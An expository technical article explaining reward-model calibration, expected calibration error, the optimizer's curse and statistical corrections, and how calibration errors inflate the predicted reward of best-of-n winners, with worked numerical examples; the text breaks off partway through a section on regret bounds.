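# How calibration errors in reward models affect planning and best-of-n selection

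## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a score to a response to a prompt, or to an action in a state. Engineers train reward models to quickly estimate things that take a lot of work to check, such as whether a proof is right, whether a program works, or whether a careful reader would prefer one answer to another. A system can then choose the response or action with the highest score. Reward models are also a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage that adjusts a language model so that its responses get higher scores.

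A reward model's scores are estimates, and their errors matter more at some score levels than at others when a system selects the highest-scoring candidates. Calibration, an idea from weather forecasting, concerns one kind of error. A reward model is calibrated if the items it scores at 0.7 are worth 0.7 on average, and the same holds for its other scores.

### Scores, true rewards and two ways of choosing

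*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes a reward model as a function from a prompt and a response to a single number. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", a reward model might give the response "408" a score of 0.8 and the response "418" a score of 0.3. The true reward is the quantity that the score stands in for. In this example it is correctness, so the true reward is 1 for 408 and 0 for 418. For a summary, the true reward could be a rater's mark.

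The responses come from a base policy, which is the language model before any selection. If the policy gets this multiplication right in six out of ten attempts, its mean true reward on the prompt is 0.6.

Best-of-n selection does not change the language model. It samples n responses to one prompt from the model (the base policy) and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) specifies a random choice among responses that tie for the highest score. With n = 4, the language model answers the multiplication four times, the reward model scores all four answers, and the user sees only the selected one.

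Planning means choosing among actions, or whole sequences of actions, by their predicted total reward. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. A good state pays 1 and a bad state pays −1. An action leads to the good state 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, but the agent's learned model puts the chance at 60% and therefore predicts 0.2. Now add a second action, not in their example, that pays a certain 0.4. A planner that compares predictions takes the second action and gives up 0.2. (The agent in their example learns where actions lead and already knows the rewards. A planner with a learned reward can make the same mistake, since it too compares predictions.)

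Some methods fall between the two. A process reward model scores unfinished solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search that extends each of K partial solutions by M candidate next steps, scores all K × M results with a process reward model, keeps the best K, and repeats. The true reward of a partial solution is then the probability that the language model, continuing from that point, reaches a correct final answer.

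### The definition, and the distribution inside it

Write S for the score of an item and R for its true reward. The reward model is calibrated if, at every score s that occurs,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = s.$$

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state this condition in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, where it means that 70% of the responses with a score of 0.7 are correct. Pohle (2020) uses the same condition in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* for forecasts of the mean of any numerical outcome, including ratings. The condition applies only to groups of responses. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration gives the number of events that will occur but not which ones, so a score of 0.7 doesn't identify which responses in the group are correct.

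The formula averages over a collection of items, so the claim that a reward model is calibrated is incomplete until it specifies the prompts and the base policy. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0.7 to many maths answers, of which 90% are right, and to equally many programs, of which 50% are right. It is calibrated at 0.7 on the mixture, but on programs alone it overestimates by 0.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) raises the same concern about coding questions and creative writing prompts. It also notes that many RLHF reward models learn from pairwise preferences, which fix only the differences between scores, so their raw scores need to be converted before the definition applies.

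A change of base policy can break calibration too. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a process reward model into two parts:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

Here r is the score of a partial solution, q₁ is the probability that the policy that generated the training data completes it correctly, and q₂ is the same probability for the policy now in use. If a strong policy correctly completes a partial solution 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, a score of 0.8 is right for the strong policy and 0.3 too high for the weak one.

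Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts in a process reward model for visual reasoning problems. On held-out problems from one of the training datasets, with the policy unchanged, the errors centred on zero. When a small model, InternVL2.5-2B, continued the partial solutions instead, the scores were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar dataset. The two measurements used different problem sets, so the change of policy may not be the only cause of the difference, but the bias is in the direction the formula predicts for a weaker policy. *Distributional Process Reward Models*, also from 2026, sensibly reports calibration separately for each combination of dataset, language model and reward model.

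### Bins and expected calibration error

Exact scores seldom repeat, so nobody can average the true reward of all the items with a score of 0.7137. The usual remedy is to cut the score range into intervals, called bins, and to average within each. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of items; *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats both. The bin gap is the mean score minus the mean true reward of the items in one bin, so a positive gap means that the scores there are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the bin gaps, weighted by the share of items $w_k$ in each bin:

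$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k \, |\bar{s}_k - \bar{r}_k|.$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Score bin | Share of responses | Mean score | Mean true reward | Bin gap | Share × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.03 |

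The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. Half of that comes from the top bin, which holds only a tenth of the responses and where the reward model's scores are 0.30 too high on average.

ECE averages the absolute gap in each bin, so an overestimate in one bin cannot offset an underestimate in another, but errors within a bin can still cancel. In an example from *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025), half of the items have a score of 0.45 and are right 5% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.55 and are right 95% of the time. In a bin from 1/3 to 2/3, which contains all the items, the mean score and mean outcome are both 0.5, so the gap is zero even though every score is off by 0.40. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) has a similar case, with equal numbers of scores at 1/4 and 3/4 and outcomes that are coin flips whatever the score.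 The error is again zero with a single bin, but 1/4 when each score is measured separately.

Binned ECE is the same in these two cases, but selection gives very different results. When the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, best-of-2 returns an item from the better half whenever it draws at least one, which happens 75% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, compared with 0.5 for a random item. In the coin-flip case, best-of-2 averages 0.5, the same as no selection.

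Apart from sampling noise, binned ECE can never exceed the exact ECE computed score by score, because positive and negative errors in the same bin can cancel when averaged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this and gives an example in which the exact ECE is 1/2 but the two-bin ECE is ε/4, where ε can be tiny. Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation but hold fewer items, so their averages are noisier. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) works out this trade-off.

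More data does not fully remove the difficulty. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a known result about squared ECE, which averages the squares of the errors, to show that if a model can output every score in some interval around c, then for any estimator there is a distribution on which the estimator's expected value is off by about c(1 − c)/2 or more, however large the sample. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125. They propose a substitute without bins, which sorts the items by score, multiplies each item's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same score, so they share any systematic error, while their independent random errors average out. The expected value of this measure never exceeds the squared ECE, and with four or more items it is zero only for a calibrated model.

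### A calibrated score can be useless

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for selection. The base policy in the table has a mean true reward of 0.35, so a reward model that scores every response 0.35 is perfectly calibrated. But because all n responses tie, best-of-n picks one at random, and the mean true reward is 0.35 for every n. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can unfairly favour a predictor that has collapsed to a constant in this way.

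A reward model can also lose its calibration without any effect on best-of-n selection. Halving every score of a calibrated model makes it miscalibrated but keeps the responses in the same order, so best-of-n returns the same winner. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true reward best-of-n obtains depends on the scores only through their ranks.

Squared error combines both properties, and a short derivation separates them. Let m(s) be the mean true reward at score s. The error of one score is

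$$S - R = (S - m(S)) + (m(S) - R).$$

Square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes, because at any fixed score the second bracket averages to zero. What remains is the average of (S − m(S))², which is the calibration part, plus the variance of R that is left over once the score is known. That leftover variance equals the total variance of R minus the variance of m(S), so

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-R)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-m(S))^2]}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}(m(S))}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(R)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

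*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits the first of these steps to Sanders, and Pohle credits the full split to Murphy, who published it in 1973 for probability forecasts. The resolution term measures how well the scores separate good items from bad ones. It is large when the mean true reward differs a lot from one score to another, and it is subtracted because it lowers the error.

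*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a version of the squared-error decomposition for a finite number of bins. It applies to the table if every response has its bin's mean score and a true reward of 0 or 1. The calibration part is 0.0105, of which 0.009 comes from the top bin. Resolution is 0.031 and uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so the squared error is 0.0105 − 0.031 + 0.2275 = 0.207. The constant score's calibration and resolution parts are both zero, so its squared error is 0.2275. The flawed reward model therefore has a lower squared error than the perfectly calibrated constant score. Recalibration, which maps raw scores to corrected ones after training, could reduce the flawed model's error by at most 0.0105.

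Resolution has a limitation too, since it ignores whether outcomes rise or fall with the forecast. Pohle considers several forecasters of an outcome that is the sum of a knowable part and an unknowable part, each with a variance of 1. The informed forecaster reports the knowable part and has a squared error of 1. The sign-reversed forecaster reports the same number with the opposite sign. It has the same resolution, 1, but its calibration part is 4 and its squared error is 5, worse than the 2 of a forecaster who always reports the overall mean. Selecting the items with the sign-reversed forecaster's highest reports would systematically pick those with the lowest expected outcomes. Selection therefore needs scores that separate the items and a mean true reward that rises with the score.

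### Prediction gap, true reward obtained and regret

Calibration and resolution are properties of a whole collection of items, but a system that selects among candidates returns a single response or carries out a single plan. We can ask three different questions about that response or plan.

| Quantity | Definition (on average) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | predicted reward minus true reward of the selected response or policy | Can one believe the score of the thing selected? |
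| True reward obtained | true reward of the selected response or policy | How good is the result? |
| Regret | true reward of the best available choice minus true reward of the choice made | How much did the selection leave behind? |

Suppose best-of-3 chooses among candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and true rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. It returns the first, so the prediction gap is 0.3, the true reward obtained is 0.6 and the regret is 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 from every score reduces the prediction gap to zero, but best-of-3 still returns the same candidate, so the true reward obtained and the regret don't change.

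The constant score can have large regret even when its average prediction gap is zero. Suppose each sampled response to a prompt is right with probability 0.35, independently of the others, and n is 4. The average prediction gap is zero and the mean true reward obtained is 0.35. But the chance that at least one of the four responses is right is 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 0.82, so the regret is about 0.47.

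A zero gap can also hide a planning mistake. In the two-action example, the planner predicted 0.4 and received 0.4, but the other action would have given 0.2 more. The planner had underestimated the action it didn't take, so an engineer who compares predictions with outcomes only for chosen actions would not find the error.

Regret depends on which alternatives count as available. In best-of-n, the selected response can be compared with the best of the n sampled responses or with the best response the base policy could ever produce. A planner is usually compared with the best policy. For example, if all four answers to the multiplication are wrong, the regret is 0 relative to the sample and 1 relative to what the base policy could have written.

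## If the scores are calibrated, can the winner's score be believed?

The winning score in best-of-n can greatly overestimate the winner's true reward even if the reward model's errors average zero over all responses, because the highest score tends to go to a response with a positive error. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. If many bidders estimate the value of one item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) cites work on the problem from as early as 1971.

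### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that the estimates are unbiased given the truth, meaning that if an analyst estimated the same alternative many times, the average would be its true value. They showed that the recommended alternative is still worth less, on average, than its estimate.

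Ben-Haim (2019) works through a simple example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Three alternatives are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen alternative's value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as alternatives are added, but by less each time.

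Ben-Haim also gives a short proof of the general result. Let $V_i$ be the estimate of alternative i and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let w be the alternative with the highest estimate and b the one with the highest true value. Then

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds $\mu_b$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $V_w$. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages at least zero. This argument holds whether or not the errors are normal or independent.

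The size of the disappointment depends on how different the alternatives are. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. With −3, 0 and 3 it is only 0.07. (These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54, so it made the curse look much milder than it is.)

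How much the winner is overestimated also depends on whether the alternatives share errors. Suppose two alternatives are equally good and each estimate is too high or too low by one unit, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's average error is zero. Similarly, a reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount gives no answer an advantage over the others.

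### Sixteen responses with noisy scores

Suppose a reward model scores responses to a single prompt. The true rewards R of the base policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, and each score S is R plus independent standard normal noise. Given a response's true reward, its score is right on average, so this is the setting of the optimizer's curse.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of R and the noise add up to 2. The largest of 16 independent standard normal numbers averages about 1.766, so with n = 16 the winner's score averages 1.766 × √2, or about 2.50.

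To find out what the winner is worth, note that S is the sum of two independent parts with the same distribution. By symmetry, each part accounts for half of the score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The winner is therefore worth about 1.25, and the prediction gap is also about 1.25.

This reward model is not calibrated, since responses with a score of 2 are worth only 1 on average. Its scores are correct on average among responses with the same true reward, but not among responses with the same score. Smith and Winkler call this an issue of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes beneath the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The analyst knows the estimates but not the true values when choosing, so the relevant test is whether, given the estimates, the true values match them on average.

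A score with any noise in it can't satisfy both conditions. If $\mathbb{E}[S \mid R] = R$, then $\mathbb{E}[SR] = \mathbb{E}[R^2]$. If $\mathbb{E}[R \mid S] = S$, then $\mathbb{E}[SR] = \mathbb{E}[S^2]$. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-R)^2] = \mathbb{E}[S^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[SR] + \mathbb{E}[R^2] = 0,$$

which means that every score equals the true reward exactly. An unbiased but noisy score is thus always miscalibrated.

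In this example, halving every score calibrates the reward model. It doesn't change the order of the responses, so the same response wins, but its score is now right on average.

| n | Winner's raw score | Winner's halved score | Winner's true reward | Best true reward among the n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

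Halving the scores removes the prediction gap at every n, but with 16 responses a regret of about 0.52 remains, because the best response in the sample is worth 1.77 on average and the winner is worth 1.25.

Calibrating scores can change their order. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study a chooser who sees a noisy estimate of the reward in each of n boxes and may open one. The best policy is to pick the box with the highest expected reward given its estimate. If the noise is normal and equally large for every box, this is also the box with the highest estimate, but for other kinds of noise it may not be. In their counterexample, the reward is −1 or +1 and the noise is −10 or +10. An estimate of 9 can only come from a reward of −1 and noise of +10, and an estimate of −9 only from a reward of +1 and noise of −10, so the box with the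 lower estimate has the higher reward.

Unequal noise can also change which option is picked. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate on each. One box has a noiseless estimate of 50. The other nine have very noisy estimates between 36 and 60, but each contains 45 coins. Whoever takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that the loss can be far worse. For any distribution of rewards, they construct a case in which the best policy gets at least half of the expected highest reward, while the policy of taking the highest estimate gets at most four times the reward of an average box. Their construction needs only a few very noisy boxes among many noiseless ones. Recalibration that uses only the raw score can't distinguish noisy boxes from noiseless ones, so it can make the scores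 believable without making the choice a good one.

### Why the prediction gap is zero

The result for the halved scores doesn't depend on normal distributions. It holds for any reward model and any n under three assumptions:

- the n candidates are independent draws from the base policy for one prompt;
- the selection uses only their scores, with random choice among ties;
- the scores are calibrated for the base policy's responses to that prompt.

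Let $S_i$ and $R_i$ be the score and true reward of candidate i, and let W be the number of the winner. The prediction gap is a sum with one term for each candidate, and only the winner's term differs from zero in any given draw:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_W - R_W] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{W = i\}\,(S_i - R_i)\big].$$

We hold all n scores fixed and average over the true rewards. This step requires the selection to use only the scores, so that once they are fixed, the identity of the winner (or the chance of winning, if there is a tie) gives no further information about the true rewards. We can therefore replace $R_i$ in each term with its average given all the scores, $\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid S_1, \dots, S_n]$.

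Next comes independence. The other candidates' scores contain no information about candidate i, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid S_1, \dots, S_n] = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid S_i].$$

Calibration within the prompt then makes the right-hand side equal to $S_i$, so every term in the sum is zero and the prediction gap is zero.

The proof does not depend on the winner having the highest score, so the gap would also be zero for a system that returned the second-highest candidate, or the first one in the sample with a score above 0.7. The result also holds at each score, not just on average over all winners. For example, winners with a score of 0.9 have a mean true reward of 0.9.

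Each assumption can fail in practice. The candidates in a beam search share earlier steps, so they are not independent. A system that breaks ties in favour of longer answers selects on length as well as score, and the gap can return if the reward model overrates long answers. If the scores are only approximately calibrated, the sum leaves a remainder whose size depends on the winners' scores. Calibration within a single prompt is also a demanding assumption, because engineers usually measure calibration over many prompts at once.

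### Calibrated over all prompts, wrong on each one

Suppose a reward model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and a system receives two prompts, A and B, equally often. Responses scored 0.2 are worth 0.2 on both prompts. On prompt A, half of the responses score 0.8, and these are worth 0.9. On prompt B, a tenth of the responses score 0.8, and these are worth 0.3.

Pool the two prompts, and the mean true reward of the responses with a score of 0.8 is

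$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3}{0.5 + 0.1} = 0.8.$$

The reward model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, with an ECE of zero. Best-of-n nevertheless produces a growing prediction gap.

| n | Predicted, A | True, A | Predicted, B | True, B | Predicted, average | True, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
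| 16 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The underestimate on A and the overestimate on B cancel with one response per prompt, but not with 16. The chance of getting at least one score of 0.8 rises from 50% to almost 100% on prompt A, and from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, on prompt B. Prompt B produces only a sixth of all responses that score 0.8, but 45% of the winners with that score, so those winners have a mean true reward of 0.63 instead of 0.8.

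The proof's independence assumption fails here. Sixteen responses to a randomly chosen prompt share that prompt, so the other 15 scores are evidence about what the winner is worth. If eight of the responses score 0.8, the prompt is almost certainly A and the winner is worth 0.9. If only one does, the prompt is almost certainly B and the winner is worth 0.3.

In this example, selection still raises the average true reward from 0.38 to 0.59, and it picks the right response to each prompt whenever the scores differ. The harm comes from relying on the winner's score. Suppose a system shows the winner to a user only if its score is above 0.5, and otherwise hands the question to a person. It would show an answer to prompt B 81% of the time, although those answers have a true reward of 0.3.

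The predicted average can also be too low. Suppose responses with a score of 0.8 are worth 0.77 on prompt A and 0.95 on prompt B. The pooled mean is again 0.8, but with n = 16 the predicted average of 0.74 is below the true average of 0.79. A pooled ECE of zero therefore doesn't determine the sign of the prediction gap.

Calibration on every prompt guarantees a zero average gap, but the gap can also be zero without it. If both prompts give a score of 0.8 half of the time, and these responses are worth 0.9 on one prompt and 0.7 on the other, the two errors cancel at every n. The earlier example has a gap because high scores are unreliable on the same prompt where they are rare. This is plausible for hard prompts, where most answers are bad and a high score may well be a mistake.

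The normal example has a version of the same problem. Suppose that prompts differ in difficulty, so that each prompt's mean true reward is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the responses to each prompt vary around that mean as before. Over all prompts, the true rewards now have a variance of 2 and the noise a variance of 1, so the calibrated score is two-thirds of the raw score. With n = 16, the winner's recalibrated score averages 2.50 × 2/3, or 1.67, but its true reward averages only 1.25. Pooled recalibration has cut the gap from 1.25 to 0.42. It can't close the gap, because some of the spread in the pooled scores comes from real differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

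A better correction estimates the prompt's mean as the average of its 16 scores, then halves each score's distance from that average. This brings the prediction gap back to zero. It is a simple form of hierarchical modelling, in which an analyst estimates group averages and individual values together. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

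Checking calibration prompt by prompt takes a lot of labels. Among 100 responses to prompt B, about ten will have a score of 0.8. If each of these is either right or wrong, their mean true reward has a standard error of about 0.14. That is small enough to detect an overestimate of 0.5, but reducing it to 0.05 would take about 840 responses to this prompt. A deployed system may also receive most of its prompts only once. A practical compromise is to measure calibration within groups of similar prompts, which helps to the extent that a score of 0.8 corresponds to the same mean true reward for every prompt in a group.

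### How statisticians correct a winner's estimate

Statisticians face the same problem when they test several treatments and report the estimate for the one that scored highest. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two errors in that estimate. The prediction gap is the estimate minus the winner's true mean, and the second error is the estimate minus the highest true mean among the treatments. The prediction gap minus the second error is the regret, which is how far the winner's true mean falls below the highest true mean. In the normal example with 16 responses, the winner's raw score exceeds its true reward by 1.25 and the best true reward by 0.73, so the regret is 0.52.

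Shrinkage corrects the estimates by pulling them towards a common mean. The version that Berman and colleagues test multiplies each estimate's distance from the overall mean by

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{variance of the true values}}{\text{variance of the true values} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

In the single-prompt example both variances are 1, so α = 1/2, which gives the earlier halving. Shrinkage moves noisier estimates further towards the mean, so it can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others. Berman and colleagues note that a handful of treatments gives only a rough estimate of the variance of the true values, and that shrinkage can undervalue a treatment that is truly far better than the rest.

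Smith and Winkler's own remedy is more general. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, uses Bayes' rule to compute each alternative's expected true value given all the estimates, and ranks the alternatives by that value. This removes the curse, but Ben-Haim reasonably asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions. If the prior is wrong, the corrected values match the analyst's beliefs but may still be miscalibrated against the true rewards.

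Tweedie's formula avoids part of this difficulty. For normal noise with a variance of 1, it gives the expected true value from the density p of the observed estimates alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = s + \frac{d}{ds}\log p(s).$$

In the single-prompt example, log p(s) is −s²/4 plus a constant, so its slope is −s/2 and the formula again returns s/2. Robbins reported the formula in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), which examines its use on the largest of many estimates. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists apply it to the strongest associations in genome-wide studies. They don't need to know the distribution of true effects, because the method estimates p from the whole collection of results. The formula is less suitable for reward models because it needs unbiased noise of known size, and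 a reward model may systematically overrate long or confident answers. Recalibration on responses with known true rewards doesn't require these assumptions about the errors.

Sample splitting leaves the estimates unadjusted but uses one half of the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. Because the second half played no part in the choice, its errors don't favour the winner. However, each step uses only half the data. Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to have a second model score the winner. This works only if the second model's errors are independent of the first one's, and two reward models trained on the same ratings probably share many of their mistakes.

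Confidence intervals need a separate correction. Conditional inference adjusts the interval for the fact that this particular treatment won, but Berman and colleagues point out that the interval can become infinitely long when the top treatments are nearly tied.

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for low regret, because these use all of the data to find the better treatment. Choosing the best response and forecasting its quality without bias may therefore require different procedures.

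Bastani and colleagues similarly object that recent corrections for the winner's curse fix the estimate of a policy's value but can't make an ineffective policy better. That is true when the correction comes after the choice, but a corrected estimate can still improve a later choice. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) used several estimates of risk to decide how cautious a portfolio selection method should be, with 40 assets and 100 observations. The uncorrected average made the portfolios look less risky than they were. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, made them look too risky because each portfolio was based on fewer observations. The paper's formula, which estimates the bias and subtracts it, came close enough to the true risk to identify the best level of caution.

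## How do errors in single bins change the predicted reward of the winner?

When a reward model is calibrated on every prompt, the winner's score is right on average. Real reward models are only approximately calibrated, and the prediction gap is a weighted average of their calibration errors. The weights depend on n, and for large n nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring responses.

### How often the winner comes from each bin

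For a given prompt, a response's rank u is the share of the base policy's responses that score lower than it does. A response with u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of them. If the scores are continuous, the rank of a random response from the base policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The winner's rank is below b only if all n candidates have ranks below b, which happens with probability bⁿ. The winner therefore comes from a bin between ranks a and b with probability

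$$b^n - a^n,$$

and its rank has the density $n u^{n-1}$. Gui and colleagues prove this on the way to a formula for the true reward obtained, and credit the underlying framework to Khalaf and colleagues. The density is also a density ratio: responses at the very top are n times as common among winners as among the base policy's responses, while with n = 16 a response of median rank is only about 0.0005 times as common. Tied scores don't change the formula for a bin, as long as the edge of the bin doesn't split a group of ties.

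The next table applies these weights to the first section's invented reward model with an ECE of 0.06, as if all its responses answered one prompt.

| Score bin | Ranks | Bin gap | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.05 | 40% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 | 30% | 21% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.05 | 20% | 42% | 18% | 0.1% |
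| 0.75 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | +0.30 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Weighted sum of bin gaps | | | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With one response, the sum is smaller than the ECE because the underestimate in the lowest bin offsets part of the overestimates. With 16 responses, the sum is about four times the ECE, and with 64 it almost equals the top bin's gap.

### Selection inside a bin

A weighted sum of bin gaps is not quite the whole prediction gap, because best-of-n also selects within each bin. Let Q(u) be the response curve, which is the mean true reward at rank u, and let e(u) be the score at rank u minus Q(u). The prediction gap is

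$$G_n = \int_0^1 e(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

If bin k runs from rank $a_k$ to rank $b_k$ and has a bin gap of $g_k$, this splits into

$$G_n = \sum_k (b_k^n - a_k^n)\, g_k \;+\; \sum_k \int_{a_k}^{b_k} \big(e(u) - g_k\big)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The second sum is zero when n = 1 or when the error is constant within each bin. When n is larger, the winner tends to come from the upper end of its bin, so errors there get more weight. Suppose the error in the table's top bin rises steadily from 0 at rank 0.9 to 0.6 at rank 1. The bin gap is still 0.30, but selection inside the bin adds 0.06 to the prediction gap at n = 16 and 0.21 at n = 64. The total prediction gap at n = 64 is then 0.51.

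The second sum can be the entire gap. In the first section's two examples, errors cancel within a single wide bin, so the bin's gap is zero. With best-of-2, the winner's score is still 0.20 too low on average in the example with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.125 too high on average in the coin-flip example.

Narrower bins near the top reduce this problem. Gui and colleagues note that at n = 64, about half of the winners come from above the 99th percentile. A bin that holds the top tenth of the responses is therefore much too coarse. A top bin that holds 1/n of the responses is a reasonable start, although the density of winners is still almost three times as high at its upper edge as at its lower edge.

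### Three bounds on the prediction gap

An engineer who doesn't know e(u) at every rank may still know something about its overall size. Three measures of that size each bound the prediction gap for a single prompt. Each bound has a one-line derivation and is not a published theorem.

The density $n u^{n-1}$ integrates to 1, so the gap is an average of errors and can't exceed the largest of them:

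$$|G_n| \le \max_u |e(u)|.$$

The density is never above n, so the gap is at most n times the average absolute error, which is the exact ECE for that prompt:

$$|G_n| \le n \int_0^1 |e(u)|\, du.$$

The third bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the integral of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

$$|G_n| \le \sqrt{\int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\, du}\;\sqrt{\int_0^1 e(u)^2\, du} = \sqrt{\frac{n^2}{2n-1}}\;\sqrt{\int_0^1 e(u)^2\, du}.$$

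For large n the first factor is roughly the square root of n/2. It is 2.9 at n = 16 and 5.7 at n = 64.

None of the three bounds can be improved without further information. A constant error reaches the first bound, and an error proportional to $u^{n-1}$ reaches the third. Errors confined to a tiny fraction of the top scores can come arbitrarily close to the second. Ties only flatten the density, so all three bounds also hold when scores repeat.

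The factor in the third bound has a counterpart in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The paper bounds several measures of how far best-of-n moves from the base policy. Its bound on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared density ratio minus 1, is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Adding 1 gives a bound of n²/(2n − 1) on the average squared density ratio.

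The second bound needs the exact ECE. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software engineering agents, points out that binned ECE only approximates it. Binned ECE can be too low. In the example with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, it is zero, so using it in the second bound would imply a gap of zero for best-of-2, but the actual gap is −0.20. The exact ECE is 0.40, which gives a correct but loose bound of 0.80.

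Bounding the average gap over many prompts requires averaging each prompt's exact ECE instead of using the pooled ECE.

#### Related bounds on regret

Published bounds of a similar form concern regret. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n on one prompt by two terms, up to constant factors. The first shrinks as n grows, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is

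$$\sqrt{n \cdot \text{mean squared error of the scores}}$$

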